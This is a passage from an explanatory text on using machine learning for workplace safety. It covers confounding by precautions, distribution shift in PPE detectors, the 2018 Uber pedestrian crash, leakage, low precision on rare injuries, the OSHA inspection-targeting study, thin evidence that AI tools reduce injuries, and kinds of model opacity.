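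The rule accurately predicted who would die under the usual care, but it was dangerous as a guide to admission. A hospital that followed it would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that kept their death rate low.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had almost certainly learned the same pattern in a form nobody could read. The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they decided against using the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Their caution seems justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients, and it again associated asthma with lower risk, as well as chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that those patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. They also found that 91% of the patients had a recorded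 heart rate of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. An outsider couldn't have worked that out from the numbers alone.

Many workplace precautions work like intensive care. A confined space, such as a tank or a sewer, can contain toxic gas or too little oxygen, so many employers require a permit to enter. Before signing the permit, a supervisor confirms that somebody has tested the air and that a colleague is standing by outside.

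At a hypothetical company, confined-space entry causes 1 injury per 10,000 entries with permits and would cause 50 without them. Order picking (fetching goods from warehouse shelves) causes 5 injuries per 10,000 shifts. A model trained on the injury log will rank confined-space entry as the safer work, with a fifth of the risk of picking. A manager who wants less paperwork might take this as a reason to drop the permits, which would multiply confined-space injuries by fifty. If the company has 10,000 entries and 10,000 picking shifts a year, its total would rise from 6 injuries to 50, even if the staff freed from permit work prevented every picking injury.

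The log can't warn the manager, because the recorded rate is a mixture:

recorded rate = (share of entries with a permit × rate with a permit) + (share without × rate without)

When every entry has a permit, the share of entries without one is zero, so the rate without permits drops out of the sum. That rate could be 5 or 5,000 and the log would look the same. Statisticians call this confounding, because the effect of the tank's danger is mixed up with the effect of the permit's protection.

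A cautious trial might not reveal the danger either. If crews skip the permit for 1% of entries, they make 100 unprotected entries a year, with an expected 0.5 injuries and about a 61% chance that nobody gets hurt in any of them. If nobody does, the manager may extend the trial. Once crews skip a tenth of the permits, the injury rate is 5.9 per 10,000 entries, nearly six times the rate before the trial.

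The hierarchy of controls helps to interpret such a figure. One plant may have replaced a toxic solvent with a harmless one, while another still uses the toxic solvent and relies on permits. Both may record one injury in 10,000 entries, but only the first plant's rate will stay that low on a busy night when a supervisor signs permits without checking them.

One response is to give the model more context as data. The Finnish Institute of Occupational Health (2023) drew this lesson from a four-year project with four industrial companies. Its data scientist Olli Haavisto said that a rise in overtime or production volume may point to later safety problems, and that a company can't discover such factors if it can't link its safety data to its other data. Linking the permit register to the injury log would show that every tank entry had a permit, but not what happens when there isn't one.

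### New sites, new cameras, new people

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which people use the model. It matters most when the model relies on a shortcut, a cue that accompanied the right answer in the training data but may not accompany it elsewhere.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pictures of workers in helmets, 900 of them taken outdoors, and 1,000 pictures of bare-headed workers, 900 of them taken in canteens and site offices. The rule "outdoors means helmet" is right for 90% of these pictures, and will score about the same on held-out pictures from the same collection. A company then installs the camera inside a building where 95% of workers wear helmets. The rule labels everybody as bare-headed, so it is right only about the 5% without helmets. A real detector would also use the shape of the helmet, so it wouldn't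 fail this badly, but training reinforces any cue that reduces the error.

Researchers measure the loss by testing a detector on pictures from elsewhere, usually scoring it by mean average precision (mAP). The detector draws a box around each object it finds. A box normally counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. Average precision combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of real objects that the detector found, across all confidence thresholds. mAP is the mean of this score over all types of object, so a mAP of 90% doesn't mean that the detector finds 90% of bare heads.

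*Automated non-PPE detection on construction sites using YOLOv10 and transformer architectures* (2025) reports an average precision of 92.4% for missing helmets on the developers' own test pictures, and between 85.9% and 88.2% on four outside collections. The score fell more for heads that appeared small in the picture (from 64.8% to between 57.0% and 59.2%) than for large ones (from 96.7% to between 92.8% and 94.4%). A company that mounts its cameras higher than the developers did should expect a larger drop than the average, because heads will look smaller. The outside collections are only a rough guide to performance on a new site, because many of their pictures came from search engines.

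*MMDet-Edge* (2026) comes closer to the real situation by testing its detector on sites it was not trained on. Its developers had pictures from a high-rise building, a tunnel and a coastal flood-control project. They trained the detector on two sites and tested it on the third, repeating this until each site had been the test site. It scored between 84.8% and 86.0%, compared with 89.4% overall, and missed between 9.8% and 11.0% of the high-risk items. Poor lighting could lower scores more than a change of site. Strong backlight cut the score of YOLOv8n, a widely used detector, from 84.7% to 64.3%, and low light cut it to 66.2%. The developers' own detector scored much higher in these conditions, at 85.4% and 80.9%, but they were testing their own product, and some of the bad conditions were artificial.

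The detector's score in *Detection of unsafe workplace behaviors* (2025) fell only from 92.6% to 89.8% on an outside collection of helmet pictures. However, its training data had included other pictures from that collection, so the test pictures were new but of a partly familiar kind.

In research on object detectors in general, *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) found the largest losses when a detector went from varied, general pictures to one narrow setting, even after the researchers had allowed for differences in how the data sets name objects. A warehouse that buys a general detector and points it at a single loading bay is making the same change, so it may see similar losses. The buyer also can't rely on a ranking of detectors. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection from drones and ground vehicles, the ranking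 changed between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and larger models weren't consistently more robust to the change.

An average loss of four or five points could be trivial or serious. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of this research, points out that mAP alone doesn't show whether a detector missed an object, mislabeled it or drew the box in the wrong place. When the detector's job is to stop a saw, missing a hand is far more serious than drawing a box slightly too wide. Anyone buying a detector for a safety function should ask what share of people it misses under the conditions at their own site.

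Moving to a new group of workers can also cause a shift, especially with wearable sensors. *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring* (2026) reports that stress detectors are much less accurate on people who were not in the training data. It cites Hughes and Zhang, who found that the performance of a model with a reported accuracy above 98% collapsed when they split the data so that no person appeared in both the training and test sets.

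Such inflated scores can arise when researchers divide a recording into short overlapping windows and assign them at random to training or testing, as they often do. *A multimodal EMG–IMU dataset and multi-dataset benchmark* (2026), on recognising movements from muscle and motion sensors, reports this flaw in its own test. In one of its data sets, neighbouring windows shared 12 of their 16 samples, so the test could include near-copies of the training data from the same person, and a model could score well by recognising the wearer rather than the movement.

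Evidence on lifting posture is more indirect. *Capability of Machine Learning Algorithms to Classify Safe and Unsafe Postures* (2024) cites one classifier with 80.45% accuracy on people outside its training data, and another with over 90%. The first used one sensor and the second used eight, and the lifts also differed, so the gap doesn't show how much accuracy falls with new workers.

These are all tests on collected data. Years of records from ordinary workplaces would be more informative, but they may take a while to appear. Huber, Anzengruber-Tanase and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety*, note that industrial use of advanced systems remains fairly limited beyond pilots, and that real sites pose difficulties that many organisations aren't prepared for.

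### A pedestrian away from the crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

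| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
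| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors worked, and radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The problem was how the software predicted movement. It combined an object's earlier positions with a likely goal based on the object's class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, which showed that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and although it might have predicted the crossing from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it never classified her as one.

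When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the collision, it was designed to delay braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. After the delay, the strongest braking the design allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the design didn't allow hard braking just to reduce the impact. So the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

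A rough calculation suggests that the car could have stopped normally if the software had made a correct prediction when it first classified the woman as a bicycle. The car was then about 50 metres away. At 44.6 mph, it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's normal braking limits. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away. Uber later ran a simulation with revised software, which recognised her at 88 metres and braked in time. Uber was testing its own product, but the distances make the result believable.

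The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, among other things. Several of the software's faults were rules that engineers had chosen, such as discarding an object's history or waiting a second before braking. The crash is therefore weak evidence against trained models as such, but much better evidence that a system with good sensor data can still fail because its designers assumed that people would cross where they were supposed to. The designers of a driverless forklift could easily make the same assumption about painted walkways, which would endanger anyone who pushed a trolley straight across the aisle.

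### Decisions that change next year's data

Context can also change when people act on a model's output. Suppose two factory yards are equally dangerous, and an inspector finds an average of one unguarded machine per visit at each. Last year's records happened to make yard A look worse, so the inspectorate visits A eight times and B twice, and records eight faults at A and two at B. A model trained on recorded faults will rate A as four times as bad, and the inspectorate will keep sending most of its visits there. Because each year's records mostly reflect where the inspectors went, they seem to confirm the ranking. Counting faults per visit would correct the comparison between A and B, but it wouldn't help assess a third yard that nobody visits.

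If the model predicts injuries and inspections prevent them, the error goes the other way. Suppose a depot has 12 injuries in a year without inspections and 4 in a year with them, and the inspectorate visits any depot predicted to have more than 8. After a year with 12 injuries, the inspectors visit and the number falls to 4. The model, trained on the latest year, then rates the depot as safe, so the inspectors stay away and the number returns to 12. The 4 is misleading for the same reason as the low death rate of the asthma patients. It also distorts any measure of the model's accuracy, because a correct warning that led to prevention looks like a false alarm.

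An inspectorate can limit both problems by recording its visits as data and choosing some of them by lottery. If 10 visits in every 100 are random, every workplace has some chance of an inspection, and the findings from those visits don't depend on the model's earlier advice. Caruana (2017) noted in a talk that collecting the correct data on asthma would be unethical, since it would mean withholding care from people who need it. It would likewise be wrong to send workers into tanks without permits to measure the effect. An extra random inspection, however, takes no protection away from the workers it covers, although it uses up a visit that might have gone to a more dangerous site.

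### Putting the context back

A causal model is the most direct answer to precautions that hide a hazard. It estimates what would happen if someone changed a practice, whereas an ordinary model predicts what will happen if practice stays the same. Its builder first maps what affects what. In the confined-space example, gas in the tank causes injuries, the danger of gas is the reason for the permit, and the permit reduces injuries. The builder then tries to estimate each effect from the data. Here this would fail, because the log contains no tank entries without a permit. The failure is still useful, because it shows that the log can't justify relaxing the permits. The manager would need to find the injury rate without permits from another source, such as gas readings or accident reports from plants where people went in without one.

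The method depends on somebody knowing that permits matter. If the builder leaves them out of the diagram, the calculation will still run but give the wrong answer. Caruana and colleagues thought that adding causal analysis to their models would be tremendously useful but difficult.

Cruder repairs, such as removing a feature, need the same knowledge. The pneumonia researchers could have removed asthma, but when developers remove a feature and retrain, the model may shift its weight to correlated features. If a company deletes "confined space" from its data, the model may rely on "gas detector issued" instead. A rule against relaxing any precaution because of a low injury rate would protect the tank workers better and need no new software.

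When the site or camera changes, the obvious remedy is to retrain the detector on local images. Even Ultralytics, a company that distributes a training set of protective-equipment pictures, tells users to run their final evaluation on independent images from the place where they intend to use the detector. Collecting these images can take a lot of work. To measure a miss rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, a company needs roughly 384 independent pictures of bare heads. If 2% of its workers go without helmets, it would have to check about 19,200 heads to find that many. It could instead photograph volunteers without helmets in the car park, but the detector might then learn to associate the car park with bare heads.

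*Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025) reports that surveys repeatedly identify differences between sites and the burden of retraining as barriers for companies with few labelled pictures or fast-changing conditions. A building site changes every week, so retraining once won't be enough. Retraining on the local log also doesn't help with the confined-space problem, because that log has the same gap as the old one.

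Developers can also state the limits within which a system is fit for use. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022), from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, considers this step very important but adds that it is often impossible to define completely the complex environments in which people use such systems. Uber's testing shows both the value and the weakness of limits. The company restricted its cars to mapped roads, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage away from a mapped route, but operators had to watch the weather themselves. The crash happened on a mapped route and a dry road. Limits can exclude only the conditions that people think to list, and Uber's did not mention people crossing between crosswalks.

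Detecting unfamiliar inputs could cover some of what the list leaves out. Steimers and Schneider recommend models that calculate how uncertain each prediction is, so that a system can ask a person to check the doubtful ones. A robot arm can move to a safe state before the check. They also explain that a simple confidence score isn't enough. A classifier divides possible inputs into regions, such as "person" and "no person", and a large distance from the dividing line normally signals a reliable answer only where the training data were plentiful. Elsewhere the line's position is close to guesswork, so the distance doesn't show how reliable the answer is. A worker in a silver heat-resistant suit, unlike anybody in the training pictures, might get a score of 0.02 for "person", which would wrongly suggest that the area is almost certainly empty.

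A separate check on how closely a new picture resembles the training data would be more likely to catch him. It would also react to many harmless changes, such as snow or a newly painted floor, and frequent stops create pressure to make the system less sensitive, as happened when Uber delayed its brakes. A robot arm can usually stop and wait for a person to look, but a car at 45 mph can't reach a safe state within a second. The check also doesn't help when the problem is a hidden precaution, because the models that misjudged asthma patients and tank entries had been trained on many similar cases.

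The easiest way to get context is to ask the people who do the work. Doctors explained the asthma rule as soon as they saw it, and workers who enter tanks could tell the manager about permits. The Finnish Institute of Occupational Health advises companies to train staff to identify and describe the factors behind safety instead of setting them a quota of safety observations. Written descriptions can include context that a tick-box form leaves out.

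Workers' experience also has gaps. Someone who has entered 500 tanks with a permit has had about a 5% chance of being injured, and may believe that the paperwork is pointless. That belief is based on the same evidence as the model's ranking. A company considering a change to its permits would do better to ask the person who reads the gas detector.

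## Predictive accuracy and injury prevention

A model that fits past records may not predict new accidents, and even accurate predictions may not prevent any. Developers can show that a model fits the past using only old records, but to show that it predicts, they have to test it on events that happened after the period it learned from. Showing that it prevents injuries requires comparing workplaces that used it with similar ones that didn't, and very few people have done that.

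### Twenty injuries in 10,000 worker-months

Injuries are rare, so even a forecast with impressive scores can be hard to use. Suppose a company with about 830 workers tries to predict each month who will get hurt. In a year it has 10,000 worker-months, 20 of which include an injury. Its model flags 80% of the worker-months with an injury (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the injury-free ones unflagged (its specificity).

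| | Injury | No injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 499 | 515 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,481 | 9,485 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 ÷ 515, or 3%. There are about 31 false flags for every one that precedes an injury. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, and the model's is 95%. A program that always predicts "no injury" would be 99.8% accurate but would never warn anybody, so a buyer learns almost nothing from a vendor who quotes only accuracy for a rare event.

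A precision of 3% can still be useful. The average worker-month has a 0.2% chance of an injury, so a flagged one is about 15 times as risky. The benefit depends on how the company responds to a flag. A supervisor could easily have a five-minute talk with ten flagged people a week, but giving a month off on full pay for each of the 515 flags, to prevent at most 16 injuries, would be out of all proportion. For half its flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the model could make only 16 false flags a year, which would require a specificity of 99.84%.

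Precision also depends on how common injuries are in the test data. Developers often balance their training data by copying injury records or deleting injury-free ones, because a model trained on the raw data may learn to predict "no injury" every time. This is reasonable for training, but testing on balanced data gives a misleading precision. On a test set with 1,000 injuries and 1,000 injury-free months, the same model would flag 800 of the injuries and 50 of the injury-free months, for a precision of 94%, but 97% of its flags at the company would still be wrong.

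Many papers combine precision and sensitivity (which they call recall) in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either part is low. The company's model scores 0.06.

### Predicting who gets hurt, and how badly

Real forecasts can be worse than this invented one. In *Prediction of Workplace Injuries*, Sadeqi, Asgarian and Sibilia (2019) used employee records from 2016 to predict who would get hurt in 2017. Two of the three researchers worked for Cority, which sells safety software. The team gave its model 38 features, including age, number of absences and the risk assessment scores of each employee's site, and tested it on 3,057 records from one organisation.

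A model trained on 12,225 other records from that organisation had a precision of 7%, a sensitivity of 6% and an F1 score of 0.06. The researchers then added 46,046 records from a second organisation, giving more weight to those that seemed most relevant to the first. Precision rose to 11%, sensitivity to 12% and F1 to 0.12. The researchers describe this as a 100% increase in F1, which is correct, but the better model still missed 88% of the people who got hurt, and 89% of the people it flagged were not hurt. It isn't clear how much better than chance this is, because flagging people at random gives a precision equal to the share who get hurt, and Sadeqi and colleagues give that share only as a range of 1–7% across their data sets. The model's precision could therefore be eleven times that of random flagging or less than twice as high.

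A better-known line of research predicts the outcomes of incidents instead. Baker, Hallowell and Tixier (2019), in *AI-based Prediction of Independent Construction Safety Outcomes from Universal Attributes*, used more than 90,000 incident reports that an oil and gas company had collected on five continents since the early 2000s. A program with hand-written rules searched each report for 80 "universal attributes", which are basic descriptors of the work such as a ladder, welding or a slippery surface. The researchers trained models on 90% of the reports to predict four outcomes from these attributes, and tested them on the other 10%. Safety staff had recorded the outcomes separately when they filed the reports.

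| Outcome | Categories | Best F1 (out of 100) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 59 | 44 |
| Type of injury | 4 | 56 | 22 |
| Type of incident | 6 | 43 | 16 |
| Body part | 6 | 38 | 16 |

Every model beat random guessing. Baker and colleagues describe severity as well predicted, but that overstates a gain of 15 points on a choice between two categories. For the more important category, injuries that needed more than first aid, the best model scored 37, compared with 23 for random guessing.

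However, the data contain only incidents, so the models can estimate how an accident would turn out but not how likely one is. Suppose roof work has 1 accident in 10,000 shifts and half of its accidents cause a serious injury, while loading lorries has 100 accidents in 10,000 shifts and 5% cause a serious injury. A severity model would rate a roof accident as ten times as likely to be serious. But loading causes 5 serious injuries per 10,000 shifts and roof work causes 0.5, so a manager who wants fewer serious injuries should probably start with loading.

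Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that knowing what kind of injury to expect is probably more useful than knowing its likelihood, because a crew can then choose the right protection. That makes sense for a crew that has already been assigned a job, but not for a manager deciding which of 50 sites needs attention. They write that to predict likelihood, a developer would need descriptions of work where nothing went wrong, perhaps from site diaries or daily plans. Few companies collect these in a usable form.

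The South Korean labour ministry tested its inspection model against injuries from a later year, as testing a forecast requires. It didn't test whether inspecting the listed workplaces would reduce the working days they lost to injury.

### Inputs that contain the answer

Some models get high scores because their inputs include information that exists only after the accident, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose a developer predicts injuries in March using each worker's hours for March. Workers who get hurt on the 5th and go home will have very low hours, so the model learns that low hours predict injury. It will do very well on old records, including those held out from training, but nobody could use it on 1 March to forecast that month's injuries because the hours wouldn't be available yet.

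Baker and colleagues found leakage in most of the construction studies they compared with their own. The models in those studies used inputs that are known only after an accident, so a supervisor could not supply them when planning work. One study that predicted whether accidents would be fatal used "structure collapse" and "falling from roof" as inputs. Others used the type of injury, and one used the injured body part. Models that take whole accident reports as input have a similar problem, because they tend to rely on sentences about the injury rather than the conditions beforehand.

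Baker's team tried to prevent this by using only attributes that somebody could observe before an accident, but the program still took them from reports written afterwards. In the paper's example, a worker trips on a cable, and the program infers the attribute "object on the floor" from his trip. That attribute is then among the strongest predictors of slips, trips and falls. On thousands of other shifts, there may have been a cable on the floor that nobody tripped over or recorded. The models also predicted eye injuries much better than injuries to any other body part, with an F1 of 83, perhaps because people rarely mention a small particle in a report unless it got into someone's eye.

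A supervisor who ticked off the same attributes at the start of a shift might therefore get much less accurate predictions than the paper reports. A company could find out by having supervisors do this for a few months and then scoring the predictions. A simpler precaution is to date every input and delete any that the company would not have known when it needed the forecast.

### From a correct flag to a prevented injury

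A correct prediction prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it and the action works. As a rough guide:

injuries prevented = injuries × share flagged in time × share of those flags acted on × share of those injuries that the action prevents

In the company with 20 injuries, the model flags 80% of them. Suppose supervisors act on half of all flags, partly because they know that nearly all are false, and their interventions prevent a quarter of the injuries they target. About 258 interventions would then prevent 2 injuries (20 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25). Raising the model's sensitivity to 100% would increase that number only to 2.5, while making the interventions twice as effective would increase it to 4. A machine guard can prevent even more injuries because it protects everyone who uses the machine, whether or not the model flags them.

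The places with the highest predicted risk may not be the places where action prevents the most injuries. For example, a foundry with 30 injuries a year might already follow every rule, while a sawmill with 12 injuries a year has no guards on its blades. An inspection might prevent one injury at the foundry and four at the sawmill. An inspector who went where a model predicted the most injuries would still choose the foundry, even if the predictions were perfect.

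### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

The best evidence that a trained model could prevent injuries comes from American safety inspections. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied Site-Specific Targeting, an OSHA programme that ran from 1999 to 2014. An annual survey collected injury figures from 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. OSHA put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list.

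Many of OSHA's area offices could not visit every workplace on their list, so software chose at random which ones they should inspect. This gave the researchers a fair comparison between workplaces with similarly high rates, some assigned an inspection and some not. Their randomised sample contained 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. (A serious injury here is one that causes days away from work.)

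The researchers then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented with the same number of inspections at other workplaces. They trained one model to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection. A second model compared inspected and uninspected workplaces with similar features to predict how much an inspection would reduce that number. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a blog post about the study, quotes the results.

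| Which workplaces get the inspections | Injuries prevented, compared with OSHA's programme |
|---|---|
| Those with high injury rates two years earlier (OSHA's programme) | 1.0 |
| Those with the most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Those with the most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Those with the largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 |

Machine learning more than doubled the estimated benefit, but a simple ranking by four years of records would have achieved most of that gain. If OSHA's programme prevented 100 injuries, the simple ranking would have prevented 190 and the two trained models 210 and 220, or 11–16% more than the ranking. As the blog post points out, injury rates vary a lot from year to year, so a workplace with one bad year may have nothing left to fix when the inspector comes. Averaging over four years removes much of that noise, and a regulator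 can explain the rule to any employer who asks.

That is still worth having if it takes no extra inspections. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the three researchers put the total gain over OSHA's programme at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and nearly $1 billion in social benefits over a decade. On the ratios in the table, the four-year rule would account for about 12,000 of the 16,000. The researchers acknowledge that the "black box" nature of many such models raises concerns about transparency and fairness. An agency would have to weigh those concerns against the benefit of preventing injuries to the remaining 4,000 workers.

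The models also predict the number of injuries, whereas OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, so part of the gain may come from visiting larger workplaces. The same bias toward larger workplaces made the South Korean comparison hard to interpret. It is less of a problem here because the study estimates injuries prevented per inspection, and one visit to a large plant can protect more people. It would matter if large plants took much longer to inspect.

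The online appendix by Johnson and colleagues includes several checks. Predicted injuries explained 68% of the variation between uninspected workplaces that the model had not trained on. Models trained only on the 2001–2006 lists and applied to those of 2007–2010 gave benefits similar to those from models trained on all the years, so the result doesn't depend on data that OSHA wouldn't have had at the time. About 15% of the sample had no injury data after the inspection year, but the share was almost the same for workplaces with and without an assigned inspection.

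The predicted benefit of an inspection is much harder to check, because nobody can observe the same workplace in the same year both with and without one. The researchers could compare average results for groups of workplaces, but they couldn't test whether the model's prediction was right for any particular workplace.

A larger doubt is that employers reported the injury figures themselves. If under-reporting stays the same after an inspection, it mostly makes the estimates less precise. But an inspection may change how employers report. Some may keep fuller records after a citation for poor record-keeping, which would hide part of the benefit. Others may report fewer injuries to avoid another visit, which would look like a benefit even if nobody was safer. A 9% fall is small enough for this to matter, because a workplace with as many injuries as before would show the whole effect if it reported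 91 of them instead of 100.

Johnson and colleagues respond by counting only serious injuries, which employers report more reliably, and by repeating the analysis without any workplace that OSHA had ever cited for record-keeping violations. They also mention earlier audits that found low rates of misreporting. These are sensible precautions, but audits compare an employer's survey answers with its own log, so they miss any injury the employer never logged.

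Better targeting also can't help at workplaces that aren't on the lists. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), by a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, describes dangerous workplaces that targeting by injury rate misses. Some have low rates because they report inaccurately, and others expose workers to conditions that haven't yet caused grave harm. Johnson and colleagues reallocated inspections only among workplaces already on OSHA's lists, all of which had reported high rates. None of their four rules would have selected a plant that hid its injuries and stayed off the lists.

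The gains from new targeting are all estimates of what would have happened, because no agency in the study used the trained models to choose its inspections. The 9% effect, by contrast, comes from inspections that OSHA assigned at random. Employers might behave differently once they knew how the new system chose workplaces. The blog post suggests keeping some inspections random, which would also let an agency measure whether the new targeting worked as well as predicted.

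### Did injuries fall?

Very few studies follow a model's output through to a change in injuries. Foreman and colleagues' 2024 review, *Establishment-Level Safety Analytics*, covered 49 studies that analysed injuries or near misses within companies, and only one of them described any action that followed from the analysis. More than half of the studies came from a single research group in India, mostly using data from steel plants. About 41% compared the performance of different techniques, but the review criticises studies for not comparing their models with the base rate, which is what one could predict without a model.

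That study, by Tsang and colleagues, concerned workers in cold storage. After introducing the software, the company gave workers more time to recover from the cold and had them wear at least three layers of insulating clothing, among other measures. Injuries fell from 12 a week to 5. These measures may well have worked, but the review mentions no comparison group. If the figures describe two single weeks, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. If the clothing made the difference, a manager could have recommended it without the software.

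Before-and-after comparisons are especially unreliable when a company acts after a bad year. Suppose it has 100 equally dangerous depots, each with an average of 4 injuries a year. By chance, the ten worst depots in any year will average about 8 injuries. If the company installs fatigue alarms at those ten, their average will probably fall back to about 4 the next year even if the alarms have no effect. The vendor could then truthfully report that injuries halved. OSHA's random assignment avoids this error because the uninspected workplaces used for comparison had also had similarly bad years.

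Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed research on whether AI-based safety tools reduce injuries and illness among workers. They found 1,255 articles published from 2018 to early 2024, read 359 in full, and judged only two eligible. The quality of one of these was too low for it to be used.

The other was a randomised trial by Anan and colleagues (2021) of a chatbot for neck, shoulder and back pain among 94 engineers and clerical workers in Japan. For 12 weeks, the chatbot sent 48 of them daily messages with one-minute exercises and tips, answered their questions and encouraged them to resume if they stopped. The other 46 had an exercise routine of about three minutes during a daily break. The share with severe symptoms fell from 77% to 33% in the chatbot group and from 76% to 67% in the other group. Three-quarters of the chatbot group reported that their pain had improved,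 compared with 7% of the other group.

These are large differences, and random assignment makes them much more credible than the cold-storage figures. But the participants rated their own pain and must have known whether they were using a chatbot, so some of the improvement could come from their expectations. The trial also had no third group that received the same exercises by an ordinary timed message, so we can't separate the effect of artificial intelligence from that of a daily reminder. The review also lists an odds ratio of −1.12 for one result, which must be a mistake because odds ratios can't be negative. Above all, a trial of stretching among office workers has little bearing on whether a camera can keep a forklift from hitting someone.

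Jetha and colleagues conclude that it may be premature to recommend widespread use of artificial intelligence for workplace safety. They base this on a lack of evidence, which doesn't show that the tools are ineffective. The review had strict criteria, excluding case studies, reports outside academic journals, studies without a comparison group, and pilots that didn't measure injury or illness. About 10% of the articles rejected after a full reading, or roughly 36, concerned a workplace tool but didn't measure its effect on workers' health. The review left out studies that only used artificial intelligence to analyse existing data, which would exclude the OSHA research. Because a paper had to mention artificial intelligence explicitly, the review could have missed a good trial of a driver-monitoring camera if the paper didn't use the term. Companies may also have unpublished results, but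 buyers can't check them.

In *Innovative Technologies to Improve Occupational Safety in Mining and Construction Industries*, Bęś, Strzałkowski and colleagues (2025) discuss sensors in machines, clothing and helmets that warn when miners and machinery get too close to each other. They write that this technology has made operators safer and reduced serious and fatal accidents, but they give no injury counts or comparison group to support the claim. Such warnings plausibly help, but without figures, mine managers can't tell whether to expect a 5% reduction in accidents or a 50% one, or whether spending the same money on separate routes for people and vehicles would do more.

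Trials are scarce partly because studying rare injuries requires very large ones. Suppose a wearable alarm prevented a fifth of injuries at the company's rate of 20 per 10,000 worker-months. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial would need about 14,700 workers with the alarm and 14,700 without it for a year. Randomizing whole sites instead of individual workers would require even more, because workers at the same site share many of the same risks. For a trial of pain, 94 people can be enough because pain is common, which partly explains why the one usable study measured it.

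Few employers have 29,400 workers doing similar jobs, but an insurer or an industry association could organise a trial across many companies. Companies usually install alarms at a few sites at a time, so they could draw lots to decide which sites get them first and compare injuries until the rest have them too. OSHA produced its evidence in much the same way, choosing workplaces at random because its offices had more on their lists than they could visit.

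## Opacity: what is hidden about a decision, and whether it matters

Even if a large trial shows that an alarm prevents injuries, a worker can't learn from it why hers went off this morning. Whether that matters depends on who wants the reason and what they would do with it. A worker can do without the reason for an alarm that has just made her jump clear of a forklift, but she will want one if she loses her job because of a risk score.

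### Opaque to whom?

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything relevant to explaining what it does. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time as well as the system. The same program can be clear to the engineer who wrote it and opaque to the worker it monitors, and it can become opaque to the engineer too after a colleague updates it.

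Which information is relevant depends on the question. Suppose a camera system fails to stop a press. A technician may need to know that a chip overheated, while the operator wants to know whether her new gloves caused the failure. A list of the numbers inside the model would help neither. Zednik points out that developers can usually read all these numbers, yet are often the first to ask for a further explanation. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), he has since argued that there are several black box problems rather than one.

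### Secrecy, lack of expertise and scale

Burrell (2016) identified three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises as secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. They need different remedies.

A secret model may be simple. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* mentions a program that courts use to estimate how likely people are to reoffend. The program is a black box because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that its workings are simple enough to follow. Disclosure would solve this problem, but there can be good reasons for secrecy. If a labour inspectorate published its formula for choosing workplaces to inspect, employers could learn which entries to leave out of their logs.

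Disclosing information about a model doesn't help people who can't interpret it. A safety manager with no training in statistics would learn little from a page of coefficients without a course or an adviser. Howard warns that this kind of opacity could spread if schools train new safety practitioners to rely solely on black-box systems, because the whole profession could lose skill.

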